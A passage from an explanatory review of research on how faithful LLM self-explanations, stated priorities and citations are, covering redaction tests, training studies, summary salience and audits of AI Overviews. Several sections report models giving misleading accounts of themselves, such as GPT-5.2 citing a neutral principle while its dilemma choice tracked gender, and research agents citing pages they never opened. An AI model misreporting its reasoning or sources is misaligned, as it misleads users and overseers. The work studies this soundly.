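| Falcon 40B | Generally much better than the others at redacting reviews and stories, but worse than Falcon 7B on location questions |
| Falcon 7B | Very poor at listing words |

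Nobody could have predicted this pattern from the models' size or general ability, and users cannot tell which result in such a table applies to their task. Madsen and colleagues conclude that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

Changes to the prompt made little difference to Llama 2 70B's results. In one variation, the researchers asked some questions about what "you" would need to classify the text and others about what "a human" would need, because "you" might matter if the model had knowledge of itself. The two wordings gave nearly the same results, which would make sense if the model was answering from general knowledge of which words matter to readers.

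The check can go wrong in two opposite ways. One is that a model may guess the redacted words from the remaining text, as Huang and colleagues suspected ChatGPT of doing. In the library article from the first section, redacting "voted" and "close" leaves "The council … 7 to 2 to … the Elm Street library". The first missing word is easy to guess, and the second can be inferred from the last sentence, about the library closing in March. The model could still infer what had happened, so the check would mark the keywords as unfaithful even if the model had relied on them.

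A model may also misinterpret redaction and answer "unknown" whenever it sees a placeholder, in which case any list of words would pass the test. Madsen and colleagues reply that mentioning redaction in the prompt barely affected accuracy, and that Llama 2 70B did about equally well whether a program or the model itself inserted the placeholders. These points are reasonable, but neither shows how the models would have answered if unimportant words had been redacted. Redacting the same number of random words would show this directly.

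Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that tests based on removing words are unsuited to self-explanations. One of their reasons is that LLMs don't always give the same answer twice, so a single run should not be treated as conclusive. Madsen and colleagues ran each text only once, with settings that kept randomness low. Using a single run is a serious problem when judging one explanation, but it matters much less for an average over the 25,000 film reviews in the test set. The implication task had only 277 examples, so averaging helps less there.

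All five of these models date from 2023, and some later evidence is more favourable. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) covers a related kind of explanation, in which the model edits a text so that its own answer should change. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words that people had marked as important. These gains could come from better self-knowledge or from greater skill with language, which a model needs to write a convincing negative version of a positive review.

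### Keywords that people would have chosen

If models pick the words that a human reader would pick, their lists should agree more with human highlights than with the results of methods that analyse the model's internals. Brandl and Eberle (2024) tested this in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, using film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, and English news articles that might contain evidence of forced labour. People had already marked the words or passages that justified the correct label.

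The researchers asked Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B for the same kind of evidence. Without a limit, the models returned about 80 per cent of the words in a review, whereas human annotators had marked around 30 per cent. The researchers therefore told the models to name no more words than the annotators had marked.

They also used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the network to divide the model's score for its answer among the input words. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of choices overlap no more than expected by chance and 1 when they are identical.

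On the English reviews, three of the models agreed with people at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.60, and Mixtral at 0.32 to 0.35. Agreement was mostly lower in Danish and Italian, although Llama 3.1 reached 0.54 to 0.59. In most comparisons, LRP's selections had a kappa close to 0 with both the human highlights and the models' own lists.

Agreement was lower on the news articles, which are closer to what people ask models to summarise. It ranged from 0.24 to 0.44 for evidence of physical and sexual violence, which has a distinctive vocabulary, and from 0.06 to 0.16 for abuse of vulnerability, a vaguer category.

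Brandl and Eberle then masked each set of words and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The human highlights, the models' own lists and the LRP words were about equally faithful overall, though their order changed between tasks and models. Brandl and Eberle see this result as favorable to self-explanations, which are easier to obtain than LRP scores and match human choices better.

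The human highlights suggest a more cautious reading, because masking the words the annotators marked did about as much damage as masking the words the models named, even though the annotators knew nothing about these models. A model could reach this level of faithfulness just by naming the words people tend to underline. The comparison with LRP also repeats a puzzling result from Huang and colleagues: very different words score about the same. Part of the explanation is that the words LRP ranked highest were usually in the instructions, such as the definition of a category, and not in the review or article.

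The strongest evidence that models draw on knowledge of themselves that other models lack comes from free-text explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its behaviour more than another model's explanation did, even when the other model was stronger. Still, between 5 and 15 per cent of the self-explanations were highly misleading. It is an open question whether lists of keywords have the same advantage.

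### Training models to name the right words

Deletion can identify influential words, so a developer can use it to teach a model to name them. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with the 7B and 13B versions of Tulu 2, a family of models built on Llama 2.

For each training text, they recorded the model's own answer, then replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and measured how far the probability of that answer fell. They treated the word whose replacement caused the largest fall as the correct explanation. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". They trained each model on 50,000 such explanations, mixed with 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions so it would keep its other abilities.

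After training, the model had to name one word for each new text. The table shows how often redacting that word changed the model's answer.

| Task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of social media posts | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 19.9% | 45.7% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Topic of a news headline | 24.8% | 19.9% | 18.5% | 28.1% |

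Five of the six results improved, most of them substantially. Training the models on correct labels for the same tasks did not have this effect, so the gain came from the explanations.

Many posts contain no single word that could change the answer, which limits the figures even after training. On a sample of 1,000 posts, the words that deletion had identified as most influential changed the 7B model's answer only 34.2 per cent of the time. Each post has only two possible labels, so no other single word could do much better, and the trained model's 30.0 per cent is close to the limit. The other 70 per cent of its explanations therefore didn't necessarily name the wrong word.

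The improvement extended to some situations the models had not trained on. When they could list any number of words, the share of lists that changed the answer rose from 21.6 to 45.1 per cent for the 7B model and from 23.4 to 43.5 per cent for the 13B model. Longer lists are more likely to change an answer, but the trained models also did better when Doi and colleagues compared lists of equal length.

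Training helped less on other tasks. Training the 13B model on the sentiment of posts raised its score by 7.2 percentage points on implication and 4.4 on news topics. The words it named still suited the new task. For headlines they were names like "Iraq" and "Google", while for posts they were often words like "not", "hate" and "miss".

It is less clear whether the models learned about themselves or about which words usually matter to any classifier. Training one model on another model's most influential words would help distinguish these possibilities. Li, Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison for other kinds of explanation and found that models had an advantage when explaining themselves.

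Rewarding a model only for naming influential words could also encourage it to name too many. To avoid this, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, adding "secretly" before "stayed" in "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report" might change the model's answer from saying that Jordan was being helpful to saying that Jordan wanted the credit. The model was rewarded for mentioning the inserted word if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it had not.

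They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B this way. The correlation between what influenced the models and what they mentioned rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and it reached 0.69 on a set of questions outside the training data. Ordinary training on examples only taught the models to say, when asked directly, whether an inserted word had changed their answer. They still failed to mention those words when explaining their answers.

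The training did not transfer well from one kind of influence to another. After training on random insertions, Llama improved somewhat on phrases expressing the user's opinion, but training on those phrases did not help it with random insertions. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. Cheah and colleagues could not explain the difference. A provider who trained a model to report one kind of influence would have to test the others separately.

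### The equivalent test for a summary

Neither training experiment included summarisation, and Doi and colleagues name generative tasks as a gap in their work. The redaction check would need some changes, because a summary has no label to flip and a model rarely answers "unknown" when asked for one. A version for summaries could work like this:

1. The model summarises an article and lists its keywords.
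2. A program redacts every occurrence of those keywords, including other forms such as "closes" for "close".
3. In new sessions, the model summarises the redacted article, say, 20 times.
4. The tester repeats steps 2 and 3 with several sets of random words that occur as often in the article as the keywords do.
5. The tester counts how many of the original summary's claims survive in each case, whatever their wording.

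Matching the frequency matters because redacting a word that appears ten times does more damage than redacting one that appears once. The random words should also be content words, since nobody would be impressed by a keyword list that beat "the" and "of". If q(K) is the average share of claims that survive without the keywords, and q(R) is the average share that survive without random words, the result is

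extra damage from the keywords = q(R) − q(K)

Suppose 70 per cent of the claims survive when the keywords are redacted and 75 per cent survive when random words are redacted. Redacting the keywords then loses only 5 percentage points more of the claims than redacting random words, even though it loses 30 per cent in total. Also summarising the intact article 20 times would show how much the claims vary without redaction.

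For the library article, the test would probably show that the list "voted", "close" and "save" is missing "£400,000". Redacting this number would remove the leader's figure, so the model would have to drop the claim or use the audit's £150,000. Redacting any of the three listed words would affect the claim less directly.

Keywords have an unfair advantage in this test if the model lists them after writing the summary. It can pick prominent words from the summary, as a person could, and these will tend to matter more than random words from the article. A stricter test would compare them with keywords chosen by a different model that saw only the article and the finished summary. If the first model's keywords had no more effect than the second's, there would be no evidence that the first model had any special information about how it wrote the summary.

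No published study appears to have run this test on keywords, with or without the stricter comparison. The nearest result is in the 2025 version of the paper by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, which covers summarisation and question answering. They report that their deletion-based method can give more faithful explanations than LLMs' self-explanations. Self-explanations could be less faithful than that method's and still be much better than random words. *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) uses matched deletion tests to compare sentences ranked by LLMs with SHAP scores on long classroom transcripts, but the task is to rate teaching quality. Limpijankit (2025) examined how well explanations of news summaries let people predict a model's output on altered inputs.

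Whether the classification results transfer to summaries is therefore untested. A summary depends on more of the source's words than a label or a short answer does, so even if a model did rely on the three keywords it names, removing them might damage the summary little more than removing three random words. A longer list would be more likely to show an effect, but it would be less useful to readers who want to know at a glance what the summary was based on.

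## Whether a model can describe how it chooses what to include

A model can describe its priorities instead of listing words, for example that it puts decisions before figures and figures before reactions. This description also covers what the model leaves out. For the library article, a reader could learn from it that the summary may give a figure without the evidence against it, which the keywords "voted", "close" and "save" don't show. Two experiments from 2025 compared models' descriptions with their summaries, and the results seem to conflict.

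### Finding priorities by shortening the summary

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) inferred what models prioritise from the content that remained as summaries got shorter. They asked 13 models to summarise each document in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words, assuming that a model drops the least important content first. They chose texts that people rarely summarise, so that the models would have few existing summaries to imitate: abstracts of 200 clinical trials, related-work sections from 185 papers on language technology, discussion sections from 106 astrophysics papers, and transcripts of 90 meetings.

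To compare summaries of different documents, they tracked which questions each summary could answer. "What was the main intervention used in the study?" has a different answer in every trial, but one can ask it of them all. The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads summaries of different lengths and writes questions that most documents of that kind would answer.
2. A program groups questions that ask for the same thing, and the researchers merge any remaining duplicates by hand. This left 10 to 21 questions for each kind of document.
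3. Llama 3.1 8B answers each question from the full document and splits its answer into single claims.
4. Another model checks which of those claims the summary supports.

The answerability of question t in summary s is the share of the claims that the summary supports:

f(t, s) = (1 / |A_t|) × Σ e(a, s), summed over every claim a in A_t

A_t is the set of claims in the answer from the full document, and e(a, s) is 1 if summary s supports claim a and 0 otherwise.

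For the library article, the full answer to "What did the council decide?" might contain three claims: the council will close the library, the vote was 7 to 2, and the closure is in March. The one-sentence summary supports only the first, so the question scores 1/3. "Did anyone check the savings estimate?" scores 0 because the summary omits the audit. If the audit appeared only in summaries of 100 words or more, that question would rank low among the model's priorities. Averaging these scores over all documents of the same kind gives each question a score at each summary length.

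The scores showed a clear order. In the clinical trials, even 10-word summaries tended to cover the study's focus and the condition being treated, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) has since adapted the method to rank arguments in answers on contested topics.

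### Stated importance and actual summaries

Trienes and colleagues then asked the models to rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. They repeated this five times with the questions in a different order. The table gives average rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Ratings, one run against another | Summaries, one run against another | Ratings against summaries |
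|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Mixtral | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Average over models | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

The models' summaries followed almost the same priorities every time, but the models' own ratings of importance matched those priorities only weakly or moderately. Trienes and colleagues conclude that introspection does not give access to a model's notion of importance. The gap between the ratings and the summaries is real, but I would give some of the numbers less weight than others.

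The 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because a baseline that picked sentences at random scored 0.92. It scored that high because averaging over a hundred or more documents evens out most of the random variation, and some questions are easier than others to answer from almost any part of a text. When Trienes and colleagues compared individual claims, two runs of the same model agreed at about 0.75 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model's order of topics is therefore very stable, but the particular facts it includes vary more.

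Noise in the ratings also accounts for part of the gap. The ratings agree with each other at only 0.45, which limits how closely they can agree with anything else. By a standard statistical correction, the highest expected correlation between measures with reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.98 is about √(0.45 × 0.98), or 0.66, so the observed 0.33 is half the maximum. For GPT-4o the maximum is about 0.86 and the observed correlation is 0.50, which leaves a substantial gap that noise doesn't explain.

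Another problem is that the comparison used the 200-word summaries, although the clinical abstracts averaged only 290 words. A model has to leave out little at that length, so a question's score may depend mostly on how detailed its full answer is. The three physicians who rated "What significant statistical results are reported?" all gave it 5. The model rated it 4.0, but its summaries scored only 2.5 when converted to the same scale. A summary that gave the main result and omitted the secondary ones would lose points on this question, even if the model had treated statistical results as essential.

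The wording of the prompt also matters. It instructed the model to imagine being a research expert summarising for a typical reader in the field, and did not ask it to predict its own summaries. Although one option on the scale was "I would definitely include this information", a model could reasonably interpret the whole request as a question about good practice.

The comparison with people suggests that the models did answer in this way. Eighteen experts rated the same questions. On the three kinds of document for which GPT-4o has complete results, its ratings correlated on average about as well with the experts' ratings (0.49) as with its own summaries (0.50). Its summaries correlated with the experts' ratings at only 0.24. The word lists in the previous section also resembled what people would have chosen.

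Averaged over all models, the priorities in the summaries correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.24, barely above the 0.22 for randomly chosen sentences. But the experts often disagreed, so no summary could have matched them all. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.60 for meetings and 0.46 for clinical trials, but only 0.26 for language technology and 0.16 for astrophysics. Trienes and colleagues also warn that people's ratings may not reflect how they would write a summary.

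*Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) disputes the finding that models' priorities match people's only weakly. It reports a substantial correlation between what models treat as important and what readers highlight, after allowing for passage position and length. Both findings could be correct, because marking a passage while reading is a different task from rating an abstract question. The dispute is about whether models' priorities suit readers, and it doesn't settle whether models can describe those priorities.

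### Predicting the next summary from an explanation

Another way to judge an explanation is to see whether it helps people predict what the model will do with a different input. Chen, Zhong and colleagues call this counterfactual simulatability in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly. In one of their tests, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. When asked whether pork belly was hard to find there, it answered no.

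On yes-or-no questions, the model's answer matched the reader's expectation about 80 per cent of the time. How convincing people found an explanation was almost unrelated to how well it predicted the model's answers (a correlation of about 0.02).

Summaries are harder to predict because the same content can take many forms. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, therefore tested whether an explanation predicts the kinds of content in a summary:

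1. GPT-4 Turbo summarises a news article and explains in general terms what the summary should include.
2. It splits the explanation into elements, such as "key event" or "relevant quotes".
3. It writes new articles to which the explanation should apply.
4. It summarises the new articles, following the same instructions as in the first step.
5. People check which elements appear in each new article and in its summary.

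An article counts only if it contains every element. The two measures are:

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of new articles

precision = elements found in the new summary / elements in the explanation

Suppose an explanation lists four things a summary will include: the key decision, the main figures, any contradictory details and statements from the people involved. The library article contains all four, so it is a valid test. The summary "The council voted to close the Elm Street library, which will save £400,000 a year" includes the decision and a figure. It omits the contradictory detail, the audit, and presents the leader's statement as fact without attributing it to anyone. Two of the four listed items appear, so precision is 0.5.

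Generality depends on the range of articles the explanation fits. If the test articles were about closing a library, a school and a clinic, their average similarity might be 0.8 and generality would be 0.2. If they were about a library closure, a football final and an earthquake, the similarity might be 0.4 and generality 0.6. An explanation needs to be general as well as right, because a rule that fits only one article is of little use.

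Limpijankit and colleagues ran the same test on medical suggestions that GPT-4 Turbo gave in answer to patients' questions from a Taiwanese health website, with students doing the checking.

| Task | When the model wrote the explanation | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the summary | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the summary | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical suggestions | Before the suggestion | 0.20 | 0.51 |
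| Medical suggestions | After the suggestion | 0.26 | 0.59 |

They also tested three models, using GPT-4 Turbo as the checker. On news, precision ranged from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.93 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All three models did better here when they wrote the explanation first. The students' results showed the reverse, so the order had no consistent effect.

The medical figures are partly a product of the method. GPT-4 Turbo correctly split 96 per cent of the news explanations into elements, but only 57 per cent of the medical ones. Medical explanations are also more specific. Changing a symptom can change the right advice, whereas a rule about key events can still apply when the subject changes completely.

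### The missing baseline

The summaries probably often match the explanations by coincidence, so the news results are weak evidence of self-knowledge. Most competent news summaries mention the key event, whatever the model has written about its method. Limpijankit and colleagues did not report how well anyone could predict the summaries without an explanation, which would help show how often such coincidences happen.

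Other features of the experiment make coincidence more likely. The new articles were meant to have summaries that a person could "confidently guess" from the explanation, so the relevant elements were probably prominent. Every request for a summary also included the same worked examples, each with a summary and an explanation. The model could have imitated these examples in both its summaries and its explanations, which would make the two match without any knowledge of how it selects content.

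The researchers ran one check, in which they gave the model its original explanation along with the new article. Precision rose to 1.00, so their method can identify a summary that follows the rules. The check does not measure how often a summary would satisfy the rules anyway. Chen and colleagues had tested their own measure more severely by making models explain answers the models had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent, which showed that their questions could detect a bad explanation.

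A similar test for summaries would compare each new summary with an explanation written for an unrelated article, or by another model. Suppose the original explanation had a precision of 0.89 and the borrowed one 0.80. The original would then have added 0.09 out of a possible 0.20, or 45 per cent of the available improvement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses this calculation for classification tasks:

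normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also asks people and LLMs to predict a model's answers, first without its explanation and then with it. For summaries, Chen and colleagues suggest asking people to use the explanation to pick the real summary out from among fakes. The fakes would need to be plausible. If one summary of the library article led with the vote and another with the disputed saving, the explanation "include the key event" would not help anyone choose between them.

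### Why both results can be right

Trienes and colleagues tested a ranking of topics, while Limpijankit and colleagues tested whether broad rules hold. A model's summaries can follow its stated rules even when its stated ranking is wrong. Suppose a model's stated rules are to include the decision, the main figures and the views of opponents. A 50-word summary of the library article may include all three. A 15-word summary has to leave something out, but the rules don't specify what to drop first, so they can't be wrong about the order. If the model also rates opponents' views above the figures, but its short summaries always keep the £400,000 and drop the petition, the rating is wrong.

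The models did worse on the ranking, which a reader needs in order to tell what is missing from a summary. The size of the difference between 0.33 and 0.89 is not meaningful in itself, because one is a correlation and the other is a share of elements, and the studies used different models, texts and instructions.

### Reports from newer models

Neither experiment included a model released after early 2025. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* covers newer models and includes the baseline that the news experiment lacked. The models answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and other models predicted how they would answer for people with slightly different profiles. The first models' explanations improved these predictions by 11 to 37 per cent of the maximum possible improvement.

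The benefit varied by subject, from 6 per cent for moral dilemmas to 43 per cent for diabetes. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A summariser could likewise give a neutral rule, such as "lead with the official decision", as its reason when some other feature of the article had determined its choice.

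A model's own explanations were better than those of other models by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of the possible improvement, so an outside model could supply most of the benefit. The researchers describe extending their measure to free text as an open problem.

### Training models to report what influenced them

Training can greatly improve a model's self-reports on narrow tasks. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B how its answers to multiple-choice questions would change without a hint such as "Hint: A". Before training, the model was completely right 8.9 per cent of the time. Its answer changed in about half of the cases, but it predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent. After training, it was right 83.4 per cent of the time, compared with 58.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B trained to predict Qwen's answers.

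Training a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, so it might learn to describe how it used to behave. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on records of its earlier behaviour while penalising it for drifting from that behaviour. Its behaviour still changed somewhat, and where it did, the explanations matched the new behaviour in 79 per cent of cases on hinted questions, 82 per cent on moral judgements and 63 per cent on refusals. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

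Guo and colleagues also looked for a connection between the answer and the explanation inside the model. On the hinted questions, they replaced parts of the model's internal state with those from another question and measured the effect on both its answer and its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation had come to rely on much of the same computation as the answer. However, they trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue.

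A model may acquire a habit well before it can report it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that accurate self-reports emerged much later in training than the behaviour they described. That would fit the results of Trienes and colleagues, whose models had stable priorities but described them poorly.

The broadest test, *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), used real requests from users. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, then edited the prompt to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had apparently caused it.

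Karvonen and colleagues then trained two Qwen models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on prompts from a different source and on hinted questions that were not part of the training. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself, so the researchers found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings.

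This seems to contradict Li and colleagues, but the tasks differ. To predict how it would answer a multiple-choice question without a hint, a model can work through the question again, and it will tend to make its own mistakes rather than another model's. This shortcut helps less when the model has to predict how often an edit would change a long response. Explaining a summary is closer to the second task, so there is no strong reason to expect a model to explain its own summaries better than a well-trained outsider could.

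Training the models to write free-form explanations worked less well than training them to answer yes or no. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but misled stronger ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A model's fluent explanation of how it selected content could be misleading in the same way.

None of these training studies reports separate results for summaries, but the method of Karvonen and colleagues would suit summaries well. A tester could ask the model, "If the audit had been in the first sentence, would the summary have mentioned it?" To check the answer, the tester would move the sentence about the audit to the top of the article, generate 30 new summaries and compare them with 30 summaries of the original. If 2 of the original summaries and 24 of the new ones mentioned the audit, the correct answer would be yes.

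Anyone who can run the model can get this answer without asking it for an explanation. A self-report would be more useful to someone who has only the finished summary, but that person cannot check it.

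## How citations are attached and whether the cited text supports the summary

Unlike a self-report, a citation can be checked by readers who open the source. What they learn depends partly on how the system attached the citation and on citation correctness, meaning whether the cited text supports the sentence that cites it.

### Four ways to attach a citation

| When the system picks the source | What goes in | What comes out | What the citation can truthfully claim about origin |
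|---|---|---|---|
| While writing | The request and numbered passages | Text with markers such as [S2] | The model's input included S2, or an extract from it |
| After writing | A finished summary and a collection of passages | The same summary with links | Nothing |
| Before writing | Documents with the chosen passages highlighted | One sentence for each group of highlights | The system told the model to write the sentence from these passages |
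| In a program | Source sentences and an editing instruction | One rewritten sentence | The step that wrote the sentence received these source sentences |

The first method needs little more than an instruction to cite sources while writing. In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT this instruction with a question, five numbered passages and two worked examples. The model predicts a marker such as "[S2]" like any other token, after the clause it belongs to, so the marker can't affect that clause's wording. A passage's position may affect whether the model cites it. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) reports that models with five documents to choose from cited only the first two 81.8 per cent of the time on one dataset.

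A model that searches the web may have seen very little of the page it cites. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, recorded which pages two models opened while writing 65 research reports each. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19 per cent of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. Luna worked almost entirely from search-result extracts with a median length of 585 characters. If the library article were longer, an extract like that could easily end before the part about the audit.

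The second method adds links to text that already exists. Gao and colleagues also had ChatGPT answer questions from memory, then used a search program to attach the closest passage it could find to each statement. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, the attached passages fully supported 26.7 per cent of the statements, compared with 73.6 per cent when ChatGPT read the passages and cited them as it wrote. The answers were almost equally accurate with both methods. When ChatGPT answered from memory, it had not seen the passages that were later attached, so even the citations that fully supported its statements were post-rationalizations.

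In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) found that adding or verifying citations after drafting covers more of the text with competitive correctness, while citing during writing favours precision but leaves more statements without a source. The matching method also matters. Analysts in the study by B and colleagues preferred source sentences found by a similarity search to those found by an entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another.

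The third method reverses the order. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, divide the work into three steps:

1. The model copies out the passages worth including. A program finds them in the documents and discards any that it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence of the summary, and puts the groups in order.
3. The model writes each sentence from its group and the sentences before it. The group becomes the citation.

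If C_{i+1} is the group for the next sentence, the last step draws that sentence from

p( s_{i+1} | s_1, …, s_i, C_{i+1} )

The prompt contains the documents with the group highlighted, cut off after the last highlight. Nearby text can therefore still influence the sentence, although the formula suggests that the group is the model's only input. The selection step can also introduce errors. If the model copied out only "saves £400,000 a year" from S2, it would have dropped "Its leader said" before writing any of the summary.

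Slobodkin and colleagues tested this on sets of news articles with an early Gemini model. They used an entailment model to check the citations, which supported 79.5 per cent of the summary sentences, compared with 88.7 per cent for citations added during writing. But the citations added during writing pointed to whole documents, with an average of 844 tokens of cited text per sentence, while the selected passages averaged 93. The longer text is more likely to contain support for a sentence, but a reader takes much longer to find it.

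In *GenerationPrograms*, Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o write a small program for each sentence, which can fuse, paraphrase, compress or extract source sentences. For the library article, it might be "fuse S1 and S2, stating the decision and the leader's estimate". Separate model calls then carry out the program, and the citation lists the source sentences it used. On summaries of several news articles, the citation score (an average of the precision and recall defined below) rose from 63.8 to 94.4. The share of sentences without a citation fell from 25.4 per cent to zero, and the summaries overlapped with the reference summaries about as much as before. On question answering, citations also improved, but the answers were somewhat less accurate.

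This method has the best claim to show where a summary's content came from, because a step that receives only S1 and S2 can't copy the audit's figure from S4. The step can still add something from parametric memory, and content from elsewhere in the article could enter through its instruction, which comes from a model given the whole article. The program also doesn't show why it uses S2 and not S4.

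Wan and colleagues also gave the model finished answers and asked it for programs that would reproduce them. These programs scored 46.7 out of 100 for matching the source sentences that people had marked, compared with 13.1 when the model was simply asked for citations. A program written afterwards shows only one way the answer could have been produced, so the paper overstates the result by calling it contributive attribution, the kind that identifies what influenced the model.

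### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues' benchmark, ALCE, scores citations with an entailment model. Let φ(premise, statement) be 1 if the model judges that the premise implies the statement, and 0 otherwise. For a statement s that cites a set of passages C:

- Citation recall is 1 if C contains at least one passage and φ(C, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A citation c is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1. In other words, it does not support the statement alone, and the other citations support the statement without it.
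- Citation precision is 1 for each citation that is not irrelevant, provided that the statement has a recall of 1. Otherwise it is 0.

ALCE averages recall over statements and precision over citations. It normally treats each sentence as one statement, so the library summary counts as one: "The council voted to close the Elm Street library [S1], which will save £400,000 a year [S2]."

A strict judge would find that S1 and S2 together do not imply this sentence, because it states the leader's estimate as fact. Recall would then be 0, and both citations would get a precision of 0, even though S1 fully supports the half of the sentence it follows. A lenient judge who overlooks the missing "its leader said" would give a recall of 1. Precision would also be 1, because neither source supports the whole sentence alone, so neither citation counts as irrelevant.

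Splitting the sentence into its two claims gives a more sensible result with the strict judge:

| What the judge checks | Judge | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | Strict | 0 | 0 |
| The whole sentence | Lenient | 1 | 1 |
| Each claim with its own citation | Strict | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each claim with its own citation | Lenient | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the summary also cited S5, which says that the library closes in March. S5 would be irrelevant under the lenient judge, because it supports nothing in the sentence and the other two sources are enough without it. Recall would stay at 1, but precision would fall to 2/3.

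If the missing words ("which its leader says will save £400,000 a year") were restored, either judge would give the whole sentence full marks. The summary would still leave out the audit, but neither measure covers omissions.

Checking smaller claims has the same problem as deletion tests. S2 is hard to interpret without S1, so a judge may reject a claim that the article supports. B and colleagues dealt with this by showing their analysts the sentences before and after the cited one.

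The definition of precision also mishandles partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a sentence with two citations, where the first supports the whole sentence and the second supports only one of its claims. ALCE counts the second as redundant, although a careful writer might well have included it. If another source stated both the vote and the saving as fact, citing S1 as well would lower the precision score in the same way.

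Entailment models also tend to give higher scores to copied wording. A metric built on one consistently scored B and colleagues' extracted summaries above rewritten ones, even though a rewritten sentence can accurately combine several source sentences. ALCE's automatic judge matched human decisions on recall 85.1 per cent of the time and on precision 77.6 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to compare two systems over a thousand questions, but not to rely on for one disputed sentence.

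### Audits of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are summaries that Google places above its search results, with links to web pages. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending searches from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. About half of the searches were about sport.

They used Grok 4.1 Fast to split each overview into single-fact claims, with names in place of pronouns. The same model then compared each of the 98,020 claims with whatever text a program could read from the pages its overview cited. It found support for 89.0 per cent, including 4.4 per cent that the pages supported only in broader terms. That leaves 11.0 per cent. Of all claims, no cited page mentioned 7.0 per cent, a cited page contradicted 2.7 per cent, and the cited pages disagreed about 1.4 per cent.

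Comparing claims with whole pages can reveal contradictions that checking single sentences can miss. For the library summary, Grok's input would have included both the audit's £150,000 and the leader's £400,000, so it might have recorded a conflict. However, a claim passes if any page cited in the overview supports it, even if the link beside the claim leads to a different page.

Two people rechecked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 from each category, and agreed with 98. Both mistakes favoured Google. The larger uncertainty is that Xu and colleagues did not collect pages from social media or YouTube, and some weather pages had changed before they collected them. If the missing social media and video pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3 per cent. The estimate of one in nine is therefore probably too high for this set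 of searches.

Two other audits from 2026 found much less support:

| Audit | Questions | Text that the judge compared with the overview | Share supported |
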